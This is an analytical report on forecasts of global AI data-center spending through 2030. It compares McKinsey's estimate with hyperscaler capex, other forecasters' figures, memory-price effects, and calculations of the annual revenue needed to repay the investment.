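The 17 percent change in hardware prices matches Bernstein's October cut to its Rubin rack price, so a revision that large can happen within months. The type of chip makes less difference than its price suggests. 东方财富网's *伯恩斯坦拆解AI基建成本* (2026) reports that the gap between systems narrows considerably when Bernstein compares them at equal power. For buildings, Goldman Sachs reports market estimates of $15 million to $20 million per megawatt for the next generation of AI data centers, or $15 billion to $20 billion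 per gigawatt, which is above McKinsey's $13 billion.

Demand has the widest range of all the assumptions. McKinsey's scenarios differ by $4.2 trillion from lowest to highest, and other forecasters disagree by as much. Gartner (2026), one of the firms whose reports McKinsey used, now expects total data-center power demand to rise from 104 gigawatts in 2025 to 290 in 2030. That is an increase of 186 gigawatts, compared with McKinsey's 137 and JLL's 97. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) cites research by the think tank RAND that says demand for AI alone could reach 327 gigawatts by 2030, more than twice McKinsey's baseline.

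McKinsey's newer American forecast is also hard to reconcile with its worldwide one. In 2026 McKinsey expected the United States alone to need 121 gigawatts by 2030, 84 of them new. Those 84 gigawatts would be about 60 percent of the new capacity in the worldwide forecast, although McKinsey had given the country only about 40 percent of the spending. Either the American share has grown or the worldwide forecast, which McKinsey was still using in 2026, is out of date.

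### Efficiency and DeepSeek

The calculation assumes that if the same work needs 20 percent less power, companies will build less. McKinsey argues that efficiency might make little difference to demand in the long run, because developers would use the savings for more experiments and training. Its example of an efficiency gain is the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which reported that its V3 model cut training costs about 18-fold and running costs about 36-fold compared with OpenAI's GPT-4o. If AI use had stayed the same, gains like these across the industry would have made much of the planned capacity unnecessary. McKinsey calls its analysis of long-run demand preliminary and does not show it.

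The argument requires people to use AI much more. If the computing needed for a task falls by half, people must run twice as many tasks to keep the same machines busy. After a 36-fold fall, they must run 36 times as many, or choose tasks that need far more computing. According to Goldman Sachs's *Tracking Trillions*, cheaper computing reduces investment if the amount of work is fixed, but investment stays about the same if lower prices attract enough new use. Goldman Sachs's assumption is closer to the second case.

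Experience so far supports McKinsey's view. DSIT reports that the price per token, the small unit of text that models process, was 99 percent lower for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini than for earlier models. Yet the cost of training AI models had grown 2.6-fold a year since 2016. Models that reason before they answer also offset some of the savings. McKinsey notes that OpenAI's o1 cost six times as much to run as GPT-4o.

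Demand for chips did not collapse after DeepSeek's release alarmed investors in January 2025. That November, NVIDIA reported quarterly revenue of $57 billion, up 62 percent from a year earlier, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said "cloud GPUs are sold out". In April 2026, Goldman Sachs concluded that DeepSeek had not fundamentally changed the course of investment. Gartner expected data-center power demand to grow 27 percent in 2026 and said power availability was now limiting AI capacity.

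All this is evidence that demand for computing outgrew the savings, at least for a year and a half. It does not establish that the savings caused the growth, since AI might have spread nearly as fast without them. Chip sales are also an imperfect measure of use, because cloud companies order chips for customers they expect to have. Nvidia also has an interest in describing demand as strong.

In its 2026 forecast for the United States, however, McKinsey expects capacity to grow more slowly after 2030, partly because operators will install more efficient chips in existing data centers instead of building new ones. Efficiency would then reduce construction, but too late to affect the $5.2 trillion.

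### Demand as an assumption

Recomputing the total shows that McKinsey's arithmetic is sound. At its unit costs, 125 gigawatts of new AI capacity would require about $5.2 trillion in spending worldwide, and more recent prices would often raise that total. The calculation assumes the demand for this capacity, so it cannot show that anyone will need it or pay enough for it.

In the British model, McKinsey started with the value that AI could create for businesses and estimated their spending from it, so the resulting gigawatts of demand are not evidence that the value exists. It based its estimate of demand from other accelerated computing partly on forecasts of Nvidia's shipments. Those forecasts reflect what buyers plan to install, so if buyers are overbuilding, the demand estimate will be too high.

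McKinsey acknowledges that its forecast depends on companies getting value from AI, but does not say how likely demand is to fall short of the forecast or exceed it. Past growth is a poor basis for judging that, especially for a baseline that extends more than five years ahead. Carpinelli and colleagues cite Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, who said that after two years in which demand grew about 1,000 percent a year, forecasting even the next year was nearly impossible.

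## Updating the figure with actual spending and later forecasts

McKinsey has apparently left its estimate unchanged. In June 2026, the April 2025 article still gave $6.7 trillion, and the March 2026 article repeats the rounded number. The largest buyers have since reported another year and a half of spending. A rough calculation puts world spending somewhat below what McKinsey's estimate implied for 2025, and above it for 2026. If spending grows at the rate in the newest forecast, the total will reach $7 trillion around the end of 2029. But part of the extra money pays for more expensive memory chips rather than more computing.

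### What the four largest companies spend

Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft spent just over $210 billion on capex in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a running tally on the blog Platformonomics, puts their total for the first nine months at more than $515 billion and their latest combined guidance for the whole year at between $720 billion and $740 billion.

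| Company | 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 | Guidance for 2026, given in January | Guidance for 2026, given in October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | about $260 billion together with Microsoft | $78.7 billion | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | about $90 billion | $51.4 billion | $175 billion to $185 billion | $195 billion to $205 billion |
| Meta | about $70 billion | $34.9 billion | $115 billion to $135 billion | $135 billion to $145 billion |
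| Microsoft | see Amazon | $45.2 billion | more than $140 billion (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170 billion |
| Total | about $420 billion | $210.2 billion | more than $640 billion | $720 billion to $740 billion |

The 2025 column is partly an estimate. Alphabet's number comes from a Morgan Stanley analyst, who used it in a conversation with the company's finance chief that Alphabet published. *Hyperscalers Plan to Live Up to Their Name*, a blog post by the broker LPL Financial, described Meta's plan to spend roughly $125 billion in 2026 as a 79 percent increase, which implies Meta's 2025 number. Fitzgerald's growth rates imply that Alphabet and Meta accounted for 38 percent of the four companies' capex in the third quarter of 2025. If that share held all year, the four spent about $420 billion.

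The companies have mostly not given figures for 2027. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks a combined $1 trillion is likely. Similarly, *Memory Prices Soar* (2026), a press release from the Taiwanese market-research firm TrendForce, forecasts that the major cloud companies' capex will grow by 50 percent in 2027. An increase of that size would take the four from about $730 billion to about $1.1 trillion.

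Alphabet and Meta could still spend less than their full-year guidance. To reach its range, Alphabet needs to spend $63 billion to $73 billion in the fourth quarter, and Meta $49 billion to $59 billion. If each only repeated its third-quarter growth rate, Alphabet would finish the year about $5 billion below the bottom of its range and Meta about $10 billion below.

Amazon has the opposite problem. Its guidance and Microsoft's add up to $390 billion, and the two had spent about $297 billion of that by the end of September. Microsoft expects to spend more than $50 billion in the fourth quarter, according to *微软最新财报出炉* (2026), from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. That leaves Amazon little more than $40 billion for the quarter, barely half of what it spent in the third. This is probably because Amazon's guidance covers only cash spending, while Fitzgerald's tally also counts finance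 leases. Accountants treat these long leases much like purchases, recording the asset's value at the start even though the company pays over several years.

Leases can greatly affect how fast a company's capex appears to grow. On Fitzgerald's numbers, Microsoft's third-quarter capex was $45.2 billion, about 30 percent higher than a year earlier. But its cash capex more than doubled to $39.4 billion, according to 格隆汇's *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026), a Chinese investment site's account of the results. Both growth rates are correct, and they differ because Microsoft had obtained much more of its equipment through leases a year earlier.

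### What the company totals include and omit

Some of this money is not for data centers, because Amazon also builds warehouses and runs a delivery network. Its cloud division, AWS, accounted for $51.1 billion (65 percent) of the $78.7 billion in the third quarter. (Fitzgerald's text gives 73 percent, which is inconsistent with his own figures.) The other three companies spend a larger share on data centers. Alphabet said the vast majority of its capex went to technical infrastructure, with about 65 percent of that for servers and networking equipment and 35 percent for data centers. This is close to McKinsey's split for AI, in which chips and computing hardware take 60 percent, so the split in the April 2025 estimate has held up well.

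Company capex also includes ordinary cloud computing as well as AI, and the companies do not report the two separately. McKinsey's $6.7 trillion total is therefore a better comparison than its $5.2 trillion for AI.

The omissions are larger. The four-company total leaves out Oracle, the Chinese cloud companies, the AI developers that buy their own machines, and neoclouds, which rent out accelerators. It also leaves out governments, colocation companies, ordinary businesses with server rooms, and most of the power plants that McKinsey counts.

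Other companies also build data centers for hyperscalers to lease. Meta owns 20 percent of two data-center projects, in Texas and Louisiana, that are together expected to cost $41 billion. It will lease the Texas site once it opens in 2028 and the Louisiana site once it opens in 2029. Its partners must therefore provide about $33 billion. McKinsey's total includes that money when the partners spend it, but Meta's capex does not. Such arrangements are growing quickly. EMARKETER's *Big Tech's AI spending spree lives or dies on enterprise demand* reports that Meta's obligations for future data-center leases rose from $183 billion to $279 billion in a single quarter.

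Adding developers' spending to hyperscalers' capex can count the same building twice. For example, if a developer builds a site in 2027 and Meta begins a finance lease on it in 2028, the site can appear in the developers' total for 2027 and the hyperscalers' total for 2028.

### The yearly average

McKinsey's $6.7 trillion, spread evenly over the six years from 2025 through 2030, is $1.1 trillion a year. The version that RIA Novosti attributed to The Wall Street Journal, $7 trillion over the next four years, is $1.75 trillion a year, or 57 percent more. Almost all of the difference comes from the shorter period, not from rounding up the total.

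The amount of McKinsey's total still unspent when the Journal's article appeared depends on worldwide spending in the 18 months to mid-2026. The best starting point for estimating that is spending by the four hyperscalers. IoT Analytics put their share of worldwide data-center spending at about two-thirds in 2024. The research firm Dell'Oro, whose August 2026 forecast runs to 2030, says they could represent about half. The table uses both shares.

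| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Four companies' capex in 2025 | about $420 billion |
| Four companies' capex in the first half of 2026 | about $305 billion |
| Amazon's spending outside AWS, assumed to be a quarter of its total | minus about $60 billion |
| Four companies' spending on data centers | about $665 billion |
| World spending if they account for two-thirds | about $1.0 trillion |
| World spending if they account for half | about $1.3 trillion |
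| Left of McKinsey's $6.7 trillion | $5.4 trillion to $5.7 trillion |
| Left per year until the end of 2030 | about $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion |

In August 2026, McKinsey's projection left about $5.5 trillion for the next four and a half years. Treating the whole $7 trillion as still to come would raise the total for 2025 through 2030 to more than $8 trillion, above McKinsey's baseline projection.

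McKinsey expected the build-out to speed up, so an even average is a poor guide to any single year. The firm has not published a yearly breakdown of the spending, but it can be estimated from the projected capacity additions. A new gigawatt of AI capacity costs about $33 billion at McKinsey's implied prices. Adding the cost of replacement chips and an equal yearly share of the money for ordinary computing gives a total of about $0.8 trillion for 2025, $0.9 trillion for 2026 and $1.6 trillion for 2030.

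The method in the table gives actual 2025 spending of between $0.6 trillion and $0.8 trillion, at or below that path. This fits the hesitation McKinsey found among chief executives at the time. For 2026, the companies' guidance implies between $1.0 trillion and $1.3 trillion, which is above the path. Dell'Oro Group's *Data Center Capex Surges 57 Percent in 2025 as AI Deployments Accelerate* (2026) shows that growth was already fast in 2025, and it has continued from a larger base.

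World spending could now slow markedly and still reach $6.7 trillion. On the lower estimate, it would have to grow by 10 percent a year after 2026, while on the higher one it could fall by more than a tenth and stay there. The $6.7 trillion figure looked enormous in April 2025, and one data-center executive called it "on the high end".

### Later forecasts on one basis

Forecasts published since then have headline figures ranging from $1.7 trillion to $31.6 trillion. Most of that range comes from forecasts covering different periods and from confusion between annual and cumulative figures. Dell'Oro Group's *AI buildout maintains momentum as datacentre capex to surpass $3tn by 2030*, released in August 2026, is the easiest to misread because it does not state whether the $3 trillion is for 2030 alone or for all the years up to it.

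Dell'Oro's newer figure must be for 2030 alone. Fibre Systems, a trade magazine, reported an earlier Dell'Oro forecast of $1.7 trillion by 2030 that also put 2026 spending at nearly $1 trillion. If the $1.7 trillion were cumulative, only about $0.7 trillion would be left for the four years after 2026, and spending would collapse in 2027, but Dell'Oro was predicting growth. The same reasoning applies to the newer figure, because the firm expects spending to "maintain growth momentum" through 2030.

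The table shows each forecast for the same five years, 2026 through 2030. Where a publisher gives figures for only the first and last years, the calculation assumes the same percentage growth each year in between.

| Publisher and date | Headline figure | Period | Annual or cumulative | Scope | 2026 through 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey, April 2025 | $6.7 trillion | 2025 to 2030 | Cumulative | All data centers, with power plants | about $5.9 trillion |
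| Fibre Systems on Dell'Oro, early 2026 | $1.7 trillion | 2030 | Annual | All data centers | about $6.6 trillion |
| JLL, 2026 | up to $3 trillion | to 2030 | Cumulative | All data centers | up to $3 trillion |
| Goldman Sachs, April 2026 | $7.6 trillion | 2026 to 2031 | Cumulative | AI only, with power | about $6 trillion |
| The Energy Mag on PwC, 2026 | $31.6 trillion | to 2050 | Cumulative | Buildings and computing equipment | about $4.7 trillion |
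| Dell'Oro Group, August 2026 | more than $3 trillion | 2030 | Annual | All data centers | more than $9 trillion |

PwC's forecast of $31.6 trillion through 2050 is nearly five times McKinsey's because 20 of its 25 years fall after McKinsey's projection ends. For the years both cover, PwC's forecast is about a fifth smaller. The firm expects the world to spend $1.1 trillion in 2030, up from roughly $800 billion in 2026, and $1.8 trillion a year by mid-century, according to The Energy Mag's *AI Data Centers to Draw $31.6 Trillion Through 2050, PwC Says*. Its slow and fast scenarios total about $22 trillion and almost $50 trillion, which shows how uncertain the later years are.

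The $800 billion starting point of PwC's forecast already looks too low. The four hyperscalers plan to spend roughly $660 billion on data centers in 2026, after a deduction for Amazon's other business. That would leave only about $140 billion, or 17 percent, for all other builders in the world. Both of the shares used above leave more than that for other builders.

JLL and Dell'Oro both forecast $3 trillion in spending, but Dell'Oro expects the world to spend that much in one year, while JLL expects it to take five. Their forecasts differ by a factor of three. JLL's forecast is closer to McKinsey's than it looks. JLL expects about 100 gigawatts of new capacity, and McKinsey expects 137 over the same five years. JLL's forecast works out to $30 billion per gigawatt, which is close to McKinsey's implied price for new AI capacity, so it probably leaves out most of the cost of replacing old chips.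 At JLL's price, McKinsey's capacity would cost $4.1 trillion. Replacing accelerators adds about $1 trillion, which brings the total to within a fifth of McKinsey's.

Goldman Sachs's forecast is higher than McKinsey's even when both cover the same spending and years. Its $7.6 trillion covers only AI, so it should be compared with McKinsey's $5.2 trillion. Its period also starts and ends a year later, which raises the total because the last year of a growing program is usually the most expensive. If 2031 accounts for a fifth to a quarter of the total, Goldman Sachs expects $5.7 trillion to $6.1 trillion for 2026 through 2030, compared with about $4.6 trillion for McKinsey. Higher unit costs could explain the whole difference, since Goldman Sachs's prices for chips and buildings come to about $42 billion per gigawatt.

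Dell'Oro's August forecast is far above all the others. Its early 2026 forecast was only about a tenth higher than McKinsey's separate estimate, but Dell'Oro then almost doubled its 2030 figure in about half a year. Baron Fung, the firm's vice president of research, attributed the increase to higher guidance from the hyperscalers, higher projections of data-center power capacity, and higher commodity costs.

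The first of these is weak evidence about 2030. Guidance covers the current year, with some indication of the next, and extending it for three more years assumes that the growth lasts. A forecast based on guidance will also fall if companies lower their guidance. Dell'Oro does caution that growth depends on power, supply chains and whether the investment is sustainable, and that doubtful returns from AI are holding back ordinary businesses.

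Other forecasts support the direction, at least for 2027. Yicai ran a headline in September on a Morgan Stanley forecast of $1.2 trillion in worldwide cloud capex in 2027. If the four hyperscalers spend about $1 trillion that year, and that is half to two-thirds of the world's data-center spending, the worldwide total will be between $1.4 trillion and $1.8 trillion.

The Journal's "$7 trillion over the next four years" misstates McKinsey's projection, but as a forecast made in August 2026 it was reasonable and even cautious. On Dell'Oro's path, spending from 2027 through 2030 comes to more than $8 trillion.

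### Higher prices or more capacity

More spending does not necessarily mean more data centers, because memory has become much more expensive since McKinsey made its estimate. Servers use two main kinds of memory, DRAM for the data a chip is working on and NAND flash for storage. According to Evertiq's *Memory to account for 68% of cloud giant CapEx by 2027* (2026), a trade-press report on TrendForce's research, contract prices for server DRAM rose 64 percent in the second half of 2025 and were on course to rise about another 270 percent in 2026. Prices for the flash drives used in servers were expected to rise 235 percent.

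Amazon is the clearest example of spending rising because of price rather than volume. In July 2026, it raised its capex plan for the year from $200 billion to $220 billion. Chen (2026), in *Amazon lifts 2026 capex to US$220 billion*, reports that Amazon attributed the increase to memory alone. If so, the 10 percent increase bought no additional capacity.

Server sales point the same way. Vendors took in $166.3 billion in the second quarter of 2026, 35.7 percent more than in the first, according to the research firm IDC, cited in *Server revenue hits new record high* (Gibson, 2026). But the number of servers shipped grew by only 3.8 percent, according to *產銷調查：供料限制箝制出貨力道 3Q26全球伺服器將季增2.8％* (2026) from DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology news and research company. Dividing revenue by shipments of just under five million gives an average of about $34,000 per server, up from about $26,000 in the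 first quarter.

That 31 percent increase is only a rough measure of inflation. The two firms count servers separately, and a rack full of accelerators costs many times as much as a simple machine, so a small change in what customers buy can change the average a lot. DIGITIMES found that as AI agents spread, cloud companies were shifting purchases from accelerator servers toward general-purpose and storage servers. These are normally cheaper, so the shift would tend to lower the average, and higher component prices are therefore probably a large part of the increase.

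TrendForce goes further and puts memory at 47 percent of the major cloud companies' capex in 2026 and 68 percent in 2027. These shares are hard to accept because they imply that the companies would spend less on buildings, processors, cooling systems and everything else in 2027 than in 2026, during the largest expansion in their history. If the companies spent $100 in 2025, TrendForce's growth rates would bring the total to $198 in 2026 and $297 in 2027. Memory would cost $93 in 2026 and $202 in 2027, leaving $105 and then $95 for everything else.

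The companies' own accounts do not fit a memory share of 68 percent either. Alphabet's servers and networking equipment, including their memory, make up only 65 percent of its infrastructure spending. Microsoft spends about three-quarters of its infrastructure budget on short-lived assets, which are mainly processors but also include memory and storage, so a 68 percent memory share would leave almost nothing for processors. Like TrendForce, Morgan Stanley forecasts that memory will make up more than half of cloud capex in 2027, according to Yicai's headline, but both firms may be counting memory in a way that overlaps with the price of finished accelerators.

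Even if the 47 percent for 2026 is too high, it gives an upper limit for the effect of prices. If memory cost twice as much on average in 2026 as in 2025, the $198 would have bought what $151 bought a year earlier, or what $136 bought if memory cost three times as much. Real growth would be 36 to 51 percent instead of 98 percent. Server DRAM prices rose by more than that, but TrendForce shows no price change during 2026 for HBM4, the newest type of the fast memory that sits next to an accelerator's processor.

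So capacity is also growing quickly, though more slowly than spending. Measures of electricity, which memory prices cannot inflate, confirm this. Gartner expects worldwide data-center power demand to rise by 28 gigawatts in 2026. McKinsey's projection averages 27 gigawatts a year from 2026 through 2030, with smaller additions at the start, so construction appears to be slightly ahead of that projection. Gartner also starts from a higher base than McKinsey, perhaps because it defines demand more broadly. It expects data centers to consume 565 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2026, an average draw of about 64 gigawatts, which is about half of its 132-gigawatt figure for demand.

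Buying more accelerators gives a cloud company more computing to sell, but paying higher prices for memory only raises the amount it has to earn back.

Price increases may already be easing for ordinary server memory. TrendForce reports that the contract price of the main type nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026 and rose by more than half in the second, but it forecasts a rise of only 3 to 8 percent in the fourth. Some long-term contracts now have price ceilings. The sharper increases are shifting to the fast memory used in accelerators, which TrendForce expects to cost 70 to 140 percent more in 2027. Evertiq adds that expensive memory helps Nvidia justify raising its own prices, and that cloud companies might respond by putting less memory in each system.

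### Delays

Some planned spending is delayed. Microsoft spent $45.2 billion on capex in the third quarter of 2026, after expecting to spend more than $50 billion (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B, beating expectations*). Its finance chief, Amy Hood, said some computing capacity from other companies would arrive later than planned, and Microsoft cut its guidance for 2026 by $5 billion. Hood also said demand still exceeded supply. The spending has most likely moved into 2027.

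Parts are also scarce. DIGITIMES blames the slow growth in server shipments on shortages of memory, CPUs and the substrates that chips are mounted on. The large American cloud companies still bought 11.6 percent more servers in the second quarter than in the first, while shipments by the brand-name manufacturers, which sell to ordinary businesses, fell by 5.6 percent. The biggest buyers are in effect outbidding other businesses, which are less willing to accept the higher prices. That is a risk to the $1.5 trillion that McKinsey projected for ordinary computing, at least in the number of machines it would buy.

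Gartner sees power as the current limit on AI capacity. A company can get a server within months but may wait years for a grid connection. Goldman Sachs lists physical and institutional bottlenecks among the assumptions that most affect its total, because they lengthen the build-out.

Outright cancellations seem to have been less important so far. McKinsey reported pauses in August 2025, but the hyperscalers have since raised their guidance repeatedly. Contracts now make it harder to stop spending. At the end of September 2026, Alphabet had $924 billion in future purchase commitments and another $152 billion in other obligations and leases that had not begun. The purchase commitments are more than four times its capex for 2026, though they also cover energy and parts for AI systems that it sells to customers. Meta has close to $700 billion in future commitments, including leases.

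A delay can still greatly reduce a forecast that ends in 2030. If world spending stayed at $1 trillion in 2027 and then resumed the growth that Dell'Oro's forecast implies, about 32 percent a year, the total for 2026 through 2030 would fall from about $9.3 trillion to $7.3 trillion. The drop is this large because the delay pushes the year with the highest spending past 2030. The total would still exceed the $5.9 trillion that McKinsey's estimate implies for those five years.

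## Working out how much revenue would repay the spending

AI would have to bring in about $2 trillion a year to repay McKinsey's projected $5.2 trillion of AI spending with a 10 percent return, if half of that revenue is left after running costs. Economists call this yearly amount the required revenue. Published estimates of it range from $650 billion to $6 trillion, mainly because they assume different returns, margins and equipment lifespans.

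Companies spend the $7 trillion over about six years, and the assets then earn revenue for between a few years and a few decades, so AI does not have to earn $7 trillion in any one year. Over their lives, though, the assets must bring in much more than they cost, because the revenue must also cover electricity and a return for investors. The calculation below leaves out the $1.5 trillion for ordinary computing, which has its own customers.

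### The yearly charge

Suppose a company buys a $100 server that will last five years, and its investors want a return of 10 percent a year on the money they have not yet recovered. To repay them in five equal annual payments, the server must earn $26.38 a year after running costs. In the first year, $10 of that is the investors' return and $16.38 repays part of the price. Investors are then owed $83.62, so in the second year their return falls to $8.36 and the repayment rises to $18.02. The fifth payment clears the balance, as the last payment does on a mortgage.

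For an asset that costs K, must return r a year and lasts n years, the yearly charge is:

K × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

The formula comes from valuing future payments in today's money. At a 10 percent return, a dollar received in one year is worth 1 / 1.10 dollars now, and one received in two years is worth 1 / 1.10² dollars. The charge is the yearly payment for which n equal payments, valued this way, add up to K.

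The required revenue is the annual charge divided by the share of revenue left after running costs. If half is left, the $100 server must bring in $52.76 a year.

The formula assumes that the server starts earning at once, earns the same amount every year and is worth nothing at the end. It also ignores taxes. Delay is expensive for equipment with a short life. If the server sits idle for its first year because the site has no power, it must earn $34.70 in each of the other four years, nearly a third more than without the delay.

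### Repaying the $5.2 trillion

The table applies the formula to the three kinds of asset in McKinsey's AI total, at a 10 percent return. The asset lifetimes are assumptions, so the result is an illustration and not a forecast.

| Asset | Cost | Life | Yearly charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT equipment | $3.3 trillion | 5 years | $0.87 trillion |
| Data-center infrastructure | $1.6 trillion | 20 years | $0.19 trillion |
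| Power | $0.3 trillion | 25 years | $0.03 trillion |
| Total | $5.2 trillion | | $1.09 trillion |

The annual charge is about $1.1 trillion, so required revenue is about $2.2 trillion a year if half of revenue is left after running costs. Equipment makes up 63 percent of the spending but 80 percent of the charge, because its owners have less time to earn the money back. A 15 percent return would raise required revenue to about $2.6 trillion a year.

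The next table varies the life of the equipment and the share of revenue left after running costs, keeping the return at 10 percent.

| Equipment life | Yearly charge | Revenue if 40% is left | Revenue if 50% is left | Revenue if 60% is left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $1.5 trillion | $3.9 trillion | $3.1 trillion | $2.6 trillion |
| 4 years | $1.3 trillion | $3.2 trillion | $2.5 trillion | $2.1 trillion |
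| 5 years | $1.1 trillion | $2.7 trillion | $2.2 trillion | $1.8 trillion |
| 6 years | $1.0 trillion | $2.4 trillion | $2.0 trillion | $1.6 trillion |

These amounts are somewhat too high, because owners will have retired some of the chips in McKinsey's total by the end of 2030. In the reconstruction above, 156 of the 185 gigawatts of hardware are still running then. That hardware cost about $2.8 trillion, compared with $3.3 trillion for all 185 gigawatts.

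With that correction, a four-year life gives a charge of $1.1 trillion and required revenue of $2.2 trillion, the same as the first result. A five-year life lowers the required revenue to $1.9 trillion. The correction assumes that the retired chips had already earned back their cost. If they had not, revenue from the later chips would have to cover the loss.

The right margin depends on whose revenue one counts. At an assumed price of 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, running 156 gigawatts all year would cost about $110 billion. McKinsey puts electricity at 60 to 70 percent of a data center's operating costs, which suggests total operating costs of $160 billion to $180 billion. If data center owners only rented out computing power, they could therefore cover their operating costs and repay the spending with about $1.3 trillion in revenue a year.

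Many of their customers are AI developers, who also have to pay researchers and sales staff. The money people and businesses spend on AI must cover those costs too, and the 50 percent margin is a rough allowance for them.

### Bain's $6 trillion

The highest published estimate comes from the consulting firm Bain & Company. Dina (2026), in *AI needs $6tn a year by 2031*, reports that Bain expects yearly spending on AI infrastructure to reach as much as $1.5 trillion by 2031, including upgrades to the chips, memory and networks in existing data centers. Bain assumes capital spending is about 25 percent of revenue, as it tends to be among cloud providers. Dividing $1.5 trillion by 0.25 gives $6 trillion in yearly revenue.

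This method doesn't specify how long the assets last or what return they should earn. It gives the revenue at which $1.5 trillion of yearly spending would be a normal share of revenue for a cloud company. That is well above the revenue needed for the spending to pay for itself. If half of the $6 trillion in revenue were left after running costs, the industry would have $3 trillion, twice that year's investment. If spending were 40 percent of revenue, the required revenue would be $3.75 trillion.

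Applying the repayment formula to Bain's own spending forecast gives a much lower answer than Bain's $6 trillion. According to Dina, Bain projects $5 trillion to $6.5 trillion of spending on nearly 150 gigawatts of new capacity by 2030. With McKinsey's mix of assets, equipment that lasts five years and a 50 percent margin, repaying that spending requires $2.1 trillion to $2.7 trillion of revenue a year. Another $1.5 trillion of spending in 2031 would add about $0.6 trillion, bringing the total to roughly half of Bain's figure.

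Bain's ratio has the advantage of allowing for growth. An industry that must spend more every year to keep up needs more cash than one that only has to pay off what it has already built. But the ratio is a poor guide during a rapid expansion, when spending comes before revenue. David Crawford, who chairs Bain's technology practice, said companies are building well ahead of demand.

Bain expects existing kinds of AI product to bring in $1.2 trillion to $1.8 trillion a year by 2031. Businesses would pay $1 trillion to $1.4 trillion of that for help with work such as software development, marketing and customer service, and consumers would pay $200 billion to $400 billion. Even the high end of the total is $4.2 trillion short of the revenue needed to repay the spending.

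Bain says part of the rest could come from chatbots that carry advertising ($100 billion to $200 billion or more), self-driving vehicles and other automation ($400 billion), and robots and industrial simulation ($900 billion). These add up to about $1.5 trillion. The remaining $2.7 trillion, nearly half of the total revenue needed, would have to come from products that do not yet exist or for which Bain gives no figure, such as AI-designed drugs and new battery materials.

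The $900 billion for robots and simulation is based on a 10 percent cut in research and manufacturing costs. AI suppliers would receive the full amount only if manufacturers paid them the entire saving.

*New Innovation Is Required to Fund AI's $6 Trillion Buildout* (Quinn, 2026), Bain's summary of its own report, concludes that AI must do more than boost productivity to justify the investment. That is a stricter test than the one in The Wall Street Journal's warning, which concerned only productivity. Under the repayment formula, however, the $1.8 trillion that Bain expects from existing products would come close to covering McKinsey's $5.2 trillion, so the stricter test depends a good deal on the 25 percent ratio.

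Bain's *$2 trillion in new revenue needed to fund AI’s scaling trend* (2025) put the requirement at $2 trillion a year by 2030, a third of the $6 trillion Bain estimated a year later, and the shortfall at $800 billion. Tom's Hardware's *AI buildouts need $2 trillion in annual revenue to sustain growth* gives the investment behind the 2025 estimate as more than $500 billion a year. Investment is again about 25 percent of revenue, so the whole increase in required revenue comes from higher expected spending.

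Higher prices and the inclusion of upgrades seem likelier than added capacity to explain the higher spending. OODA Loop's *$2 trillion in new revenue needed to fund AI’s scaling trend* reports that the 2025 estimate allowed for 200 gigawatts of additional AI computing by 2030, compared with nearly 150 gigawatts of new capacity in the later one, though Bain may have measured the two differently.

### JPMorgan's $650 billion

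The bank JPMorgan's estimate was about a ninth of Bain's. In November 2025 its analysts calculated that a 10 percent return on AI investment through 2030 would require about $650 billion of revenue a year "into perpetuity", according to Tom's Hardware. JPMorgan expected that investment to exceed $5 trillion. It calculated that the $650 billion was equivalent to $34.72 a month from every iPhone user in the world.

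Annual revenue of $650 billion is hard to reconcile with how quickly chips go out of date. A 10 percent return on $5 trillion is $500 billion a year, which leaves $150 billion for running costs and replacing worn-out assets. Replacing $3.3 trillion of equipment every five years would alone cost $660 billion a year. Even if the data centers cost nothing to run, $650 billion a year would repay $5 trillion at 10 percent only if the assets lasted more than 15 years on average, which is plausible for buildings but not for accelerators.

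JPMorgan's calculation therefore seems to treat the investment as nearly permanent. It may count later replacements as new investment that further revenue would have to repay. In that case, $650 billion would provide the return on the first round of spending but would not be enough to keep the data centers running as well. The $650 billion figure is best read as a minimum.

Aliaga (2026) repeats the result in *How is AI being monetized?*, written for clients of JPMorgan's asset-management arm, but describes it as the return on "current AI investments". The original covered investment through 2030, most of which companies had not yet made. Readers of the later version could easily conclude that $650 billion would repay what companies have spent so far.

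The revenue also has to arrive in time. According to Tom's Hardware, the JPMorgan analysts' biggest fear was a repeat of the telecom industry's fiber-optic expansion, when revenue grew too slowly to justify further investment. A calculation that assumes the same revenue every year forever leaves out the risk of slow growth.

### Working backward from the investment

In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (2026), Jessica Wachter, a finance professor at the Wharton School, and Jonathan Wachter of the investment firm Point72 ask what managers must believe about AI if their spending is rational. They put capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle from 2024 through 2027 at $2.45 trillion, including estimates for 2026 and 2027. They assume that investors require a return of 15 percent a year after inflation and that AI equipment loses a quarter of its value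 each year, which corresponds to a four-year life.

Their starting point is 2022, when the five companies spent $155 billion. If that was just enough to replace a quarter of their equipment, they owned $620 billion of it. In the model, companies want capital in proportion to productivity, so a rise in productivity makes them build up to a new level and then replace a quarter of the larger stock every year. The productivity increase that would justify $2.45 trillion over four years is:

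(2,452 / 620 + 0.75) / 1.75 ≈ 2.7

The investment loses money if productivity in the AI sector rises by less than a factor of 2.7. Wachter and Wachter put the sector's yearly output at $870 billion before the increase and $2.34 trillion after it, but their stated assumptions imply slightly less. Capital of $1.67 trillion must earn 40 percent a year (15 percent return plus 25 percent depreciation), or about $670 billion. The model gives capital a third of output, so yearly output must rise from about $740 billion to about $2.0 trillion.

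The model therefore has the same structure as the repayment formula, but with a margin of one third instead of one half. It requires about $1.20 of output for every dollar of capital, compared with 42 cents of revenue in the worked example. This higher ratio is why five companies' spending over four years gives nearly the same answer as McKinsey's worldwide total does.

Output in the model is value added, which excludes what companies buy from their suppliers, so sales would be higher. But the starting $740 billion includes business these companies already had, some of it unrelated to AI. The increase from that starting figure is about $1.3 trillion.

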